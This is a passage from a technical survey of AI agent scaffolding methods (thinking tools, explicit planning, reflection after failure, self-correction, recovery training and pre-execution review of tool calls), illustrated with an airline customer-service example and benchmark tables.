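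Anthropic calls reasoning before the model begins its response "extended thinking". Its 2025 post distinguished this from the `think` tool, which the model uses partway through a response to consider new information, such as a tool result. On the airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with extended thinking as with the `think` tool without examples. At the time, Anthropic recommended the tool for long chains of calls and complicated policies. It later added a note to the post recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved.

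Forcing a model that already reasons to use the `think` tool can also lower its score. GPT-5 dropped from 74.8% to 69.6% on retail tasks and from 50.7% to 42.0% on airline tasks. gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, also got worse on airline tasks but improved from 63.8% to 66.7% on retail.

Saeidi and colleagues left out the thinking versions of the Qwen models because they used much of their token budget on internal reasoning and tended to do worse at tool calling inside larger scaffolds. Their ReAct results therefore apply to models that don't reason unprompted, which should also benefit most from a prompt to write down a thought.

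### How an explicit plan works

A ReAct thought usually concerns the next call, while a plan covers several calls in advance, such as every call from reading the Boston passenger's fare conditions to committing the change.

Fan and colleagues built a scaffold for coding agents that keeps such a plan available throughout a task. In the system prompt, they instruct the model to begin any task of about three or more steps by calling a tool named `update_plan`, and they repeat the instruction in a reminder on the first turn. The tool stores the plan as a to-do list outside the conversation history, and the scaffold adds the current list to the prompt before each later turn. The context window therefore contains only the latest version of the list.

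To revise the plan, the model resends the complete list with its changes. It has to mark exactly one step as in progress, mark each step as completed when it is done, and add new steps as it discovers them. If the 4:40 flight sold out, the airline's agent could put the search back on the list and continue from there. The list is stored separately from the conversation, so it stays intact when the scaffold shortens an old conversation.

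Other scaffolds produce the whole plan before the agent acts. In *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), a coding agent first writes a repair plan of at most eight steps without changing any code. In a second turn, it receives the plan and an instruction to follow it. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), which covers BFCL's multi-turn tasks and τ²-bench retail, among others, includes a planner that makes a single model call and returns only an ordered list of actions, without argument values. Whenever the agent has to replan, the planner makes another call of the same kind to produce a new list.

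A plan made in advance can use only what the agent knows at the start. Mia Li, the simulated τ-bench customer, didn't mention that she couldn't leave before 11 a.m. until the agent had offered her earlier flights. A plan to search for direct flights and book the cheapest would have put her on the 1 a.m. departure. An agent that revises its plan after each result can take her answer into account, but every revision uses more tokens and gives the model another chance to drop something the customer asked for.

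### Planning ablations in coding

An ablation removes or replaces one component and keeps the rest of the system the same. Fan and colleagues ran one by turning their planning component on and off for four models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Solved without plan | Solved with plan | Cost without plan | Cost with plan |
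|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Planning nearly doubled the weakest model's success rate. None of the other three models improved, and their small losses weren't statistically significant. Planning cut the cost by about 30% for the two strongest models.

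The agents' logs help explain both effects. Without a plan, the 30B model ended 68.6% of its runs before editing any file, often after only a few turns. Planning reduced that share to 27.8%. The two strongest models rarely stopped early, and planning mostly reduced their repeated checking after an edit. The 550B model's median run fell from 108 turns to 74.

Fan and colleagues found the same broad pattern on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The 30B model's success rate rose from 9.0% to 13.5%, while the two strongest models again cost less to run and succeeded slightly less often. With so few tasks and one run of each, none of these differences in success rate was significant.

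Thangarajah and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and gave it plans from different models. It solved 42.8% of SWE-Bench Verified without a plan and 48.2% with its own plan. With a plan from Claude Opus 4.5, it solved between 54.2% and 56.0%, depending on the settings, and with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 57.8%.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the 15-point gain solely to the quality of the plan, but the planner could also explore the code for up to 500 turns before the 100 turns allowed for the repair. The agent without a plan had only those 100. A stronger planner may have found the cause of a bug while exploring and written it into the plan. In that case, the gain comes from a better diagnosis and more computation as well as from having steps to follow. A fairer control would give the agent without a plan the same exploration time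 and let it keep its notes.

The benefit of self-written plans also depended on the scaffold. The same model gained 5.4 points from planning in Claude Code but only 1.4 in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent, a much simpler scaffold.

Training could replace part of the planning component. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 576 successful examples in which another model had planned a repair and then carried it out. The fine-tuned model solved 52.8% of the problems without writing a plan and 55.8% with one. When trained on only the planning part of each example, the model solved 53.8% without a plan, and writing one did not improve the result. It had apparently learned habits from the plans, such as how to break up the work, and could use them without writing a plan.

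These results may not carry over to customer service. A coding agent can read all the relevant files before changing anything, but the airline's agent can't look up what a customer hasn't told it. Coding agents can also run tests, undo an edit and try again. The savings that Fan and colleagues found for strong models came largely from less repeated testing, and changing a ticket involves no close equivalent.

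The result for the weakest model seems more likely to transfer, because customer-service agents also stop too early. Saeidi and colleagues list early stopping and incomplete work among the four types of failure they identify in customer-service tasks. A visible list of unfinished steps might help with multi-part requests, such as returning three items and changing an address.

### Planning outside coding

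*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares fixed planning guidance with a sham version on customer-service tasks. The sham is needed because any extra text in a prompt can change what a model does, even if the text contains no useful plan. Across four models and 23 retail tasks, the real guidance raised the success rate by 7.2 points more than the sham, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4 points.

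That is some of the best evidence that planning can help a service agent, but it is still weak. The more usual 95% interval would reach down to about zero, and the 23 tasks cover only a small range of requests. The effect also varied by model. Qwen did 17 points better when it wrote its own plan than with the sham guidance, though this took an extra model call. Its own plans beat the fixed guidance by only 3.4 points, with an interval from −8.5 to 15.3, so they may have been no better.

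Planning can also lead an agent to do too much. In *DeliveryBench* (2025), agents try to earn money by making deliveries in a simulated city. Planning increased the net profit of GPT-5 and Qwen2.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also earned more with planning, but its expenses rose even more, so its net profit fell. It recharged its scooter when the battery had enough charge and bought things it didn't yet need. Counting only completed deliveries could have hidden this drop in profit.

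A scaffold can plan without a language model. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) used a version of the game Battleship in which the player can ask questions about the hidden ships and some answers are wrong. The simplest agent was ordinary code that tracked the ships' probable positions and always fired at the square most likely to hold a ship. It won 50.0% of 54 games. Adding a planning layer raised this to 74.1%, still with no calls to a language model. The layer estimated how much each possible shot or question would narrow down the ships' positions and chose the most informative one.

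The confidence intervals for these two results overlap slightly, although Jung and Son say they don't. The first ends at 62.9% and the second starts at 61.1%. This overlap doesn't mean the improvement is a fluke. A standard test for the difference gives about a 1% probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large, although it treats the games as independent when they used only 18 boards. A more serious problem is that the simple agent never asked questions, while the planning agent asked about 12 per game. Some of the gain could come from asking any reasonable questions, and the experiment had no agent that asked them without planning.

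The same experiment shows that built-in reasoning can substitute for a planning layer. Two models without such reasoning won no games when they chose every move themselves. The reasoning model GPT-5-nano won 29.6%, and the larger GPT-5-mini won 77.8%, about as many as the planning code. The code was cheaper to run, but someone had to write it for a game with fixed rules and a clear way to score each move. An airline could use similar code to rank flights by price and departure time. To also account for how much a customer would mind a middle seat, the code would first need that information from the customer or from earlier conversations.

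## Reflecting on a failure and trying again

Even an agent with a good plan can fail. Suppose that in a simulation of the airline task, the agent moves the Boston passenger to the 1:05 p.m. flight for $140, although the customer's limit was $80. The benchmark marks the attempt as failed and resets the booking. If the scaffold starts again with the same prompt, the model may well repeat the mistake. With reflection after failure, the prompt also includes the model's note on the first attempt, such as "I chose the earliest flight without comparing its price with the customer's limit".

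The agent in this example benefits from the note, the second attempt and the message that the first attempt failed. Much of the disagreement about reflection is about how much of the improvement comes from the note.

### Actor, evaluator and written critique

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divide the work among an actor, which attempts the task, an evaluator, which scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model, which explains the failure. One language model can fill all three roles with different prompts, and simple code can replace the evaluator. Attempt t goes as follows:

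1. The actor works on the task and leaves a record τₜ of its actions and their results.
2. The evaluator turns the record into a score, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ), which may be no more than pass or fail.
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the record, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a critique srₜ.
4. The scaffold adds srₜ to a memory that holds at most Ω notes, usually one to three, and drops the oldest note when the memory is full.
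5. The environment resets, and the actor starts attempt t + 1 with the notes in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. Shinn and colleagues limited the memory because the models of 2023 could read only short prompts. They call the method "verbal" reinforcement because the score changes the text the model reads, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changes the model's weights.

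Finding the step that caused the failure is the difficult part. In the airline example, `commit_change` ran without an error, but the agent had made its mistake several steps earlier, when it chose the 1:05 flight. A critique that identified the last call as the cause would lead the agent to correct the wrong step.

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods that resemble Reflexion but reuse feedback differently. In Self-Refine, the model drafts an output, criticizes it and revises it within a single attempt. The airline's agent could use it to improve a message before sending it, or to check a tool call before the call takes effect. ExpeL collects written lessons from many tasks and retrieves them, together with similar past attempts, for each new task. The note about comparing prices could then help another passenger on a different route, while in Reflexion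 it helps only with further attempts at the same booking.

### The gains reported in 2023

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on household tasks, questions and programming problems. The agents found out about their failures in different ways.

| Test | Task | How the agent learned that it had failed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | Find, move or use objects in a simulated house | A simple rule or a model's judgment; the simulator announced success | 22 points |
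| HotPotQA | Answer questions that need several Wikipedia articles | Comparison with the correct answer | 20 points |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions | Tests that the model had written itself | Up to 11 points |

On AlfWorld, the rule triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. With reflection, an agent built on GPT-3 and ReAct completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 attempts. Without reflection, a typical failure began when the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. It then took a long series of useless actions. A note about the missing object could prevent this on the next attempt.

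In the AlfWorld comparison, the agent without reflection could also start again, which made the comparison fairer. It stopped improving after about six attempts, while the reflecting agent continued to solve new tasks.

On 100 HotPotQA questions, the agents without reflection never corrected a first-attempt failure by retrying. Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the agent simply benefited from seeing its previous attempt. Adding a written critique to that record raised the score by a further 8 percentage points. The critique seems to have helped, at least for these models, but the agent still relied on the answer key to know when to stop.

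On HumanEval, Reflexion solved 91% of the problems, compared with an earlier result of 80% for GPT-4. The agent submitted one final program for each problem, but it could run and revise several drafts first. These results were impressive in 2023, although the models and several of the tests are now out of date.

### What a success signal and extra attempts are worth

As with pass@k, extra attempts raise a score even without reflection. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of solving the task if it gets up to three attempts and stops at the first success.

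Now suppose that writing a critique raises the chance of success on the second and third attempts to 60%. The success rate becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 92%. A study that compared this agent with a single ordinary attempt would report a gain of 42 points, but only 4.5 of those points would come from the critique.

The extra attempts help little without the success signal. An agent that makes three attempts and chooses one at random still has a 50% success rate. If a model judges each attempt and is right 80% of the time, the agent can keep the first attempt the judge accepts, or the third if the judge rejects the first two. It then succeeds 72.5% of the time. If the judge is right only half the time, the success rate falls back to 50%.

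These figures assume that every task has the same chance of success. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, its average is also 50%, but retrying doesn't help. The HotPotQA agents were close to this case. Since the average success rate isn't enough to calculate how much retrying alone would help, a study of reflection has to run the control with repeated attempts and the same success signal.

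Comparing the total number of tokens is also useful, since writing and reading critiques costs money that could pay for further ordinary attempts.

Outside a benchmark, the airline may get a tool error or a complaint, but a wrong booking often produces neither. An agent that relies on its own judgment can also mistake a correct booking for a wrong one and change it.

### Models reviewing their own answers

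Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could improve their answers without the success signal. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, code compared the answer with the correct one and stopped the process once they matched. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model kept or changed its answer without this check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

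| Model and test | First answer | Review with a success signal | Two rounds of unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The signal keeps the model from changing correct answers, so the score in that column can't fall. It also lets the model rule out an option it learns is wrong, and the common-sense test has only five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options for up to two rounds, it would have corrected half its errors and reached 87.9%, hardly worse than its actual score of 89.7%.

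Without the signal, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics questions. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct. Rewording the review prompt changed how much accuracy fell but didn't improve it.

They also found that some earlier studies had used unfair controls. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated one another, using nine responses, they answered 83.0% of the mathematics test correctly. Taking the most common answer from nine separate responses gave 88.2%, so the copies' criticism of one another was less useful than a simple vote.

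A weak starting prompt can also make reflection look more effective than it is. On a writing task with fixed requirements, Self-Refine raised the score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt and got 81.8% from a single response. Adding self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. The review prompt in Self-Refine had apparently helped by explaining the task more clearly than the first prompt did.

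Newer models often do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review their answers without feedback. The most consistent gains came on logic puzzles that require setting each variable to true or false so that a formula holds, a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. All five models improved, including DeepSeek V3.1, from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro, from 97% to 100%. At most 2.1% of all answers changed from right to wrong.

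The results were less consistent on tasks whose answers are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks, three models improved and two got slightly worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time.

A small net gain can hide many new errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Haiku's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, losing about three-quarters of the answers it originally had right. With scores this low, the second answer may have been little more than another guess.

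Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with using the same amount of computation for several independent answers, so part of their gains may come from the extra attempts. That explanation is less convincing for the logic puzzles, where a model can check each condition and has a good reason to keep an answer that meets all of them.

Two other studies fit this pattern. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains both with and without outside information, but the gains were steadier when the model could consult an authoritative source. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper proposes that a stronger model has fewer simple mistakes left to find, which would also help explain why Gemini's gains were small.

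The 2023 paper's title is therefore too broad as a description of current models. An airline agent that rereads its work can probably notice that $140 is more than $80, but it can't discover that the customer wanted an aisle seat unless that preference is already in its prompt.

### Reflection in newer agents

An agent gets more feedback than a model answering a question, because its tools return results and errors. But the scaffold still needs a way to identify which results are failures. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, tested agents that listed the datasets mentioned in 50 research papers. A fixed sequence of steps produced 158 records. An agent that used simple rules to detect poor results and retry produced 165, and adding model-written critiques raised the total to 168.

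The process changed much more than the output. The fixed workflow's log had 7,084 lines, while the log shared by the two reflecting agents had 50,189. Some of the increase is more detailed logging, and the shared log doesn't show how much of the extra activity came from the model's critiques. The critiques added seven records and lost four, a small change for a single run. Nobody checked whether the extra records were correct.

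Two cases show why critiques may have little effect. In one, the model sensibly suggested searching the paper's section on experiments, but the agent had no tool for retrieving a particular section. In the other, a rule treated an empty list of datasets as a failure, so the agent searched a theoretical paper again and got the same result. The paper may not have used any datasets, which would make the empty list correct.

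*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) adapts Reflexion for an agent that controls lights and other devices. The agent reflects during a single attempt instead of resetting the house and starting over. After every action, a model scores the agent's record for problems such as repeated errors, and a bad score triggers a critique.

On 250 requests involving several devices, five of the six models did worse with this scaffold than when they answered directly. GPT-5-mini's score, which penalizes both missing and unnecessary commands, fell from 86.2 to 84.7. But the scaffold also included ReAct, and adding reflection to ReAct changed each model's score by only about one point in either direction. Results on 25 requests about recovering from failures were too uncertain to show a clear benefit.

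The evaluator's design may have been part of the problem. The published algorithm multiplies each new score, 0 or 1, by the running product, so after a single 0 the product stays at 0. The agent then has to reflect after every later action, even a successful one. A scaffold that judged each action separately might do better.

Dong and colleagues tested Reflexion and ExpeL on current tool benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used benchmarks described earlier and VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. Their results, from October 2026, are average scores out of 100.

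| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | With Reflexion | With ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 26.2 | 34.5 | 33.6 |
| VitaBench | 11.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| BFCL v4 | 40.4 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 64.0 | 44.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 75.4 | 63.0 |

Reflexion raised all three parts of the τ²-bench score by 7 to 10 points. On BFCL, it improved scores for multi-turn conversations but lowered them for web search and for recognizing when no tool fits the request.

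These gains are hard to interpret because Dong and colleagues don't say how many attempts the Reflexion agent received or how it learned that an attempt had failed. If the agent used the benchmark's grade and could start again, an 8-point improvement on τ²-bench could come entirely from retrying. If it relied only on tool errors and its own judgment within one attempt, the same result would be good evidence that reflection helps.

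Dong and colleagues attribute the drop on VitaBench to the length of its tasks and to tool results that look normal but are wrong. When nothing in the record contradicts the agent's plan, its critique tends to repeat the plan. This explanation is plausible, but the individual scores suggest another. About three-quarters of the drop came from the in-store tasks, where the score fell from 24.8 to 11.0. The score on tasks that combine several kinds of service hardly changed, from 1.2 to 1.0.

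ExpeL also scored exactly 11.0 on the in-store tasks, as did Agent-World, a trained model that did much better on most of the other benchmarks. Dong and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from earlier papers and measured others themselves, so a difference in test conditions could explain some of the apparent harm.

### Using the success signal only in training

Developers usually have more feedback during training than an agent has in deployment, because they can build tasks with known solutions. In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) used this extra feedback for reflection during training, so that the final agent could work without reflecting. Their agent first attempted the training tasks. When an attempt failed, a separate model read the feedback and wrote a corrected version, which the researchers kept only if it passed. They then trained the agent on its own successes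 and the corrected failures.

On AlfWorld, training a Llama 2 model on its own successful attempts raised its success rate from 8.9% to 37.3%, and adding the corrected attempts raised it by another 14.1 points. The final agent did not need a success signal or a second attempt. On HotPotQA, the corrected attempts added only 2 points.

This approach teaches the agent to avoid mistakes but gives it no practice at recovering from them. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover, using examples that each contain a failed tool call, a short diagnosis and a corrected call.

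Tool-Reflection-Bench is a dataset of about 5,000 training examples and 1,000 test cases, made by damaging conversations in which every tool call was correct. The damage consisted of calling tools in the wrong order, repeating a call, leaving one out or corrupting a call's arguments. A language model wrote a suitable error message and drafted the diagnosis after comparing the correct and damaged calls. Two people then edited the diagnoses over 18 days.

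In one example, an agent planning a business trip from New York to Miami tries to arrange a car from the airport before booking the flights and hotel, so the tool has no time or destination for the car. After a diagnosis that the bookings have to come first, the agent makes the calls in the right order.

Su and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward combines three scores:

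S = (wᵣsᵣ + w꜀s꜀ + w_f s_f) / W

Here sᵣ measures how closely the diagnosis resembles the reference diagnosis, and s_f does the same for the final message. The score for the calls, s꜀, is 1 if the tool names and arguments all match the reference, in any order, and 0 otherwise. The w's are weights, and W is the total weight of the parts that appear in the reference answer.

The reward is then R = S × F, where F falls below 1 if the model leaves out a required part, adds an unnecessary one or makes the wrong number of calls. If R is very low, the model instead receives a small reward based on how similar its whole output is to the reference. This lets it learn before it can produce an exact match.

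A model can earn part of this reward for a convincing diagnosis followed by a wrong call. If the reference contains only a diagnosis and a call, weighted equally, a diagnosis with a similarity score of 0.9 would earn S = 0.45 even if the call failed. Su and colleagues don't test a version without the diagnosis, so their results can't separate the value of writing one from the value of practicing the corrected calls.

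Training raised the accuracy of all three models on BFCL v3's multi-turn conversations. Qwen2.5-7B went from 11.0% to 14.9%, Qwen3-4B from 16.3% to 20.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 5.1% to 7.1%. The models improved more at supplying missing arguments than at dealing with missing tools. Even after training, Qwen3-4B, the best of the three, failed nearly four in five conversations.

On the repair test, the comparison between training methods is more informative. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B repaired a failed call.

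| Method | One try | At least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Prompt asking for a diagnosis and a correction | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 3.2% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 26.4% |

Prompting alone improved the results, though less than training did. The result after five tries resembles pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so the first column matters more to an airline. Even the best version failed over 95% of the time in that column.

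The test results also seem inconsistent. The trained Llama model succeeded at least once in three tries on 20.5% of the cases. If each try had the same 4.7% chance of success, that figure could be at most three times 4.7%, or 14.1%. The single try may have used different settings, such as less random sampling. GPT-4.1-mini repaired only 3.1% of calls on one try, which suggests that the benchmark may also accept too few of the possible repairs.

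### How Agent-Reflex trains recovery

*Agent-Reflex* uses failures from working tools instead of single damaged calls. Dong and colleagues built 557 simulated services with their own databases, tools and checks for success. To make the faults realistic, they ran agents on nine existing benchmarks and collected 24,510 error messages. About a third were about unavailable servers, and others involved permissions, timeouts, missing records or invalid arguments.

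The right response depends on the error. An agent can wait and retry after a server fault, but repeating a call it lacks permission to make won't help. After a timeout, the agent should first check whether the call changed anything. If the airline's agent repeated a `commit_change` call that had timed out, it might charge the customer twice.

Nine models then attempted the same tasks while the simulator replaced some tool results with errors. For each task, another model compared successful and failed attempts and summarized the difference as a reusable rule. One rule for hotel bookings is not to treat a payment link as proof of payment. This produced 1,170 rules, which Dong and colleagues call skills. Comparing two attempts at the same task should give better evidence about why an agent failed than asking that agent to explain.

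The researchers used the skills to create three types of training example for Qwen3-8B:

- Self-reflection restores the simulator to the moment before the first mistake, adds the relevant skill to the prompt and lets the model continue.
- Skill recovery starts the task again with the skill in the prompt, since the original plan may have been wrong.
- User-centered reflection turns the skill into a correction from a simulated customer, such as a request to check another option.

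They kept only the successful attempts and removed the skill from the stored prompt, so the model had to learn to recover without seeing the advice. They left the user's corrections in the examples because an agent would also see those in deployment.

After fine-tuning on these examples, the model trained with reinforcement learning. It attempted each task eight times, with tool faults in a quarter of the attempts. Each attempt's reward depended on how much better it did than the average of the eight.

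A final step used the skills to identify good decisions within an attempt. For each token a that the model had generated after history h, the researchers calculated

Δ = log π(a | h, skill) − log π(a | h)

where π is the probability the model gives to that token. A positive Δ means that the token becomes more likely when the model can read the skill. Training then made such tokens more likely without the skill in the prompt, giving more weight to tokens with a larger Δ. This provides feedback on individual steps, which a single pass or fail at the end of a long task can't do.

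Training raised Qwen3-8B's average over the five tool benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6. The trained model scored 62.1 on τ²-bench and 17.5 on VitaBench, compared with 34.5 and 6.8 for Reflexion. It no longer needed a separate critique or a collection of skills when it ran.

Much of this gain could come from training on tool tasks in general. Agent-World started from the same model and also trained in simulated services, but without the reflection examples, and it averaged 53.6. The five-point difference is a better estimate of what reflection training added than the full 18.4-point gain, although the two methods differed in other ways.

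On τ²-bench, *Agent-Reflex* scored well above Agent-World on telecom tasks (71.9 to 50.9) but below it on retail tasks (68.4 to 72.8). This fits what the training was meant to teach. Repairing a phone connection often requires the agent to detect that one fix has failed and try another, while many retail tasks depend more on following the shop's rules.

Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the training and tested the resulting models with faulty tools and confusing users. These came from AgentNoiseBench, a separate benchmark whose tasks and faults they hadn't used in training.

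| Version | τ²-bench with noise | VitaBench with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.2 | 4.4 |
| Full *Agent-Reflex* | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Without self-reflection examples | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| Without skill-recovery examples | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| Without user corrections | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Without skill-based feedback on tokens | 43.7 | 9.5 |

Every part helped, and learning to continue after a mistake helped most. But removing any one part lowered the score by at most 4.6 points, compared with a total gain of 25.7 points on τ²-bench. Removing a type of example may also have reduced the amount of training data, so the drop might not be due only to the missing skill.

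The user corrections are the part of this training closest to the problem of the Boston passenger's middle seat, which the agent would learn about only from a complaint. Some of the simulated users gave deliberately bad advice, so that the model wouldn't learn to obey every correction. The airline's agent should look for another seat if the passenger objects to 22B, but if a passenger with a basic economy ticket insists that it is changeable, the agent should check the fare conditions again and refuse the change.

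## Reviewing a tool call before it runs

Reflecting on a failure helps only if the agent can still correct it. If the airline's agent cancels the Boston passenger's booking instead of changing it, an accurate note about the mistake won't restore the booking, and the airline may already have sold the seat to someone else. Pre-execution review checks the call while it is still only text.

*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) reprints the τ-bench policies, which show why it matters to review a tool call before it runs. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights, but its software doesn't enforce the rule, so the agent has to check before it makes the call. The online shop lets an agent modify the items in a pending order only once. After that, the agent can't modify the order again or cancel it, even if it left out an item the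 customer wanted to change.

Recovering from a mistake can also require information the agent no longer has. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes an alarm instead of updating it. The agent needs the old settings to restore the alarm, but keeping every earlier state in the prompt soon takes too many tokens.

A check at the end of the task comes too late to prevent such mistakes. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* tested one on τ-bench's retail tasks. The verifier rejected 61% of the wrong outcomes and 17% of the correct ones. The agent wrongly reported 21% of tasks as complete without a verifier objecting, compared with 58% in the basic scaffold. But the success rate was about the same, at 40% and 38%. A shop could send the rejected cases to its staff, but they would have to deal with changes already in the database.

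### Two designs for a reviewer

Mishra and colleagues built a reviewer from two models, as a baseline for their own method. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the scaffold pauses and does the following:

1. A retriever reads all of the customer's messages so far and picks out the policy rules that apply.
2. A verifier receives those rules and the proposed call, decides whether the call breaks a rule and explains its decision.
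3. The agent receives the explanation as feedback on its call.

The loop runs only once per call because it is slow. Mishra and colleagues call the method self-reflection, but unlike Reflexion, it doesn't require a failed attempt first.

For the Boston passenger, the retriever would probably find the rules about changing tickets and getting the customer's consent. None of these rules concerns seats, and the customer hasn't mentioned seats today, so the verifier would have no basis for rejecting 22B. It could also have trouble applying the fare rule, because the fare type is in the result of `get_booking`, and Mishra and colleagues list only the rules and the proposed call as the verifier's inputs.

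Ta and colleagues, who work at Apple, use a single reviewer that reads the whole conversation. They tested it in three arrangements:

- In the feedback loop, the reviewer approves the agent's response or explains what is wrong with it. The agent then revises the response, and the loop continues until the reviewer approves or reaches a limit, such as five reviews.
- In best-of-N selection, the agent writes several candidate responses, with different amounts of randomness, and the reviewer picks one.
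- In best-of-N grading, the reviewer gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1, and the scaffold uses the highest.

The two best-of-N versions never send a comment back to the agent, so they can't help when all the candidates contain the same mistake.

In one of Apple's examples, a user asks for the weather in New York City, and the agent proposes a call that requests the temperature in Celsius. The reviewer objects that Fahrenheit is the default for US cities, and the agent changes the call. Fahrenheit is a sensible guess for most people who ask, but the user didn't mention units. If this user had always asked for Celsius in earlier conversations, a reviewer without that history would have overridden the user's preference.

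### Results on customer-service tasks

Ta and colleagues tested the three arrangements on τ²-bench, with GPT-4o as both agent and reviewer. They wrote a short prompt that has the reviewer judge only whether the response is correct in context, and a detailed one that has it check policies, preconditions and arguments. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Set-up | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
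|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 42.0 | 62.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 |
| Feedback loop, short prompt | 40.7 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Feedback loop, detailed prompt | 40.7 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
| Selection, short prompt | 42.7 | 61.1 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
| Selection, detailed prompt | 48.0 | 61.4 | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| Grading, short prompt | 47.3 | 60.5 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Grading, detailed prompt | 46.7 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 53.8 |

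The feedback loop with the short prompt had the best average, but its whole gain of 7.1 points came from telecom. Airline fell by two conversations out of 150 and retail by one out of 342, so review appears to have made no difference in those two domains.

The telecom gain is too large to be noise. One possible reason for it is that Apple's reviewer, which ran about once per turn, checks messages as well as tool calls. Much of a telecom agent's work is telling customers what to do on their phones, and the reviewer could catch a missing step in those instructions. But current models already solve nearly all of the telecom tasks, so review could hardly help them there.

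Of the six set-ups, only grading with the detailed prompt raised the score in all three domains. Its gains of 4.7 points on airline and 2.9 points on retail could be due to chance, but it is a reasonable candidate for another test.

Ta and colleagues also classified the failures. Policy violations fell from 31% of all failures to 18%, while "over-verbalization", where the agent writes too much, rose from 10% to 27%. The total number of failures also fell, so the last two columns below convert these figures into shares of all tasks, assuming that the reviewed agent is the one that averaged 55.8%.

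| Type of failure | Share of failures, no review | Share of failures, with review | Share of tasks, no review | Share of tasks, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violation | 31% | 18% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Missed context | 24% | 15% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Wrong tool | 19% | 22% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Wrong arguments | 16% | 18% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Over-verbalization | 10% | 27% | 5.1% | 11.9% |

On this estimate, review halved the policy violations and did not change the number of tool and argument errors. The shares in those two rows rise only because the total is smaller. Over-verbalization more than doubled because the reviewer often judged a tool call incomplete when it came without an explanation for the customer.

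The 2025 study used the original τ-bench, also with GPT-4o. The table gives pass^1, the average success rate, and pass^5.

| Scaffold | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^5 | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 60.5% | 26.1% | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| ReAct | 51.8% | 22.6% | 39.6% | 18.0% |
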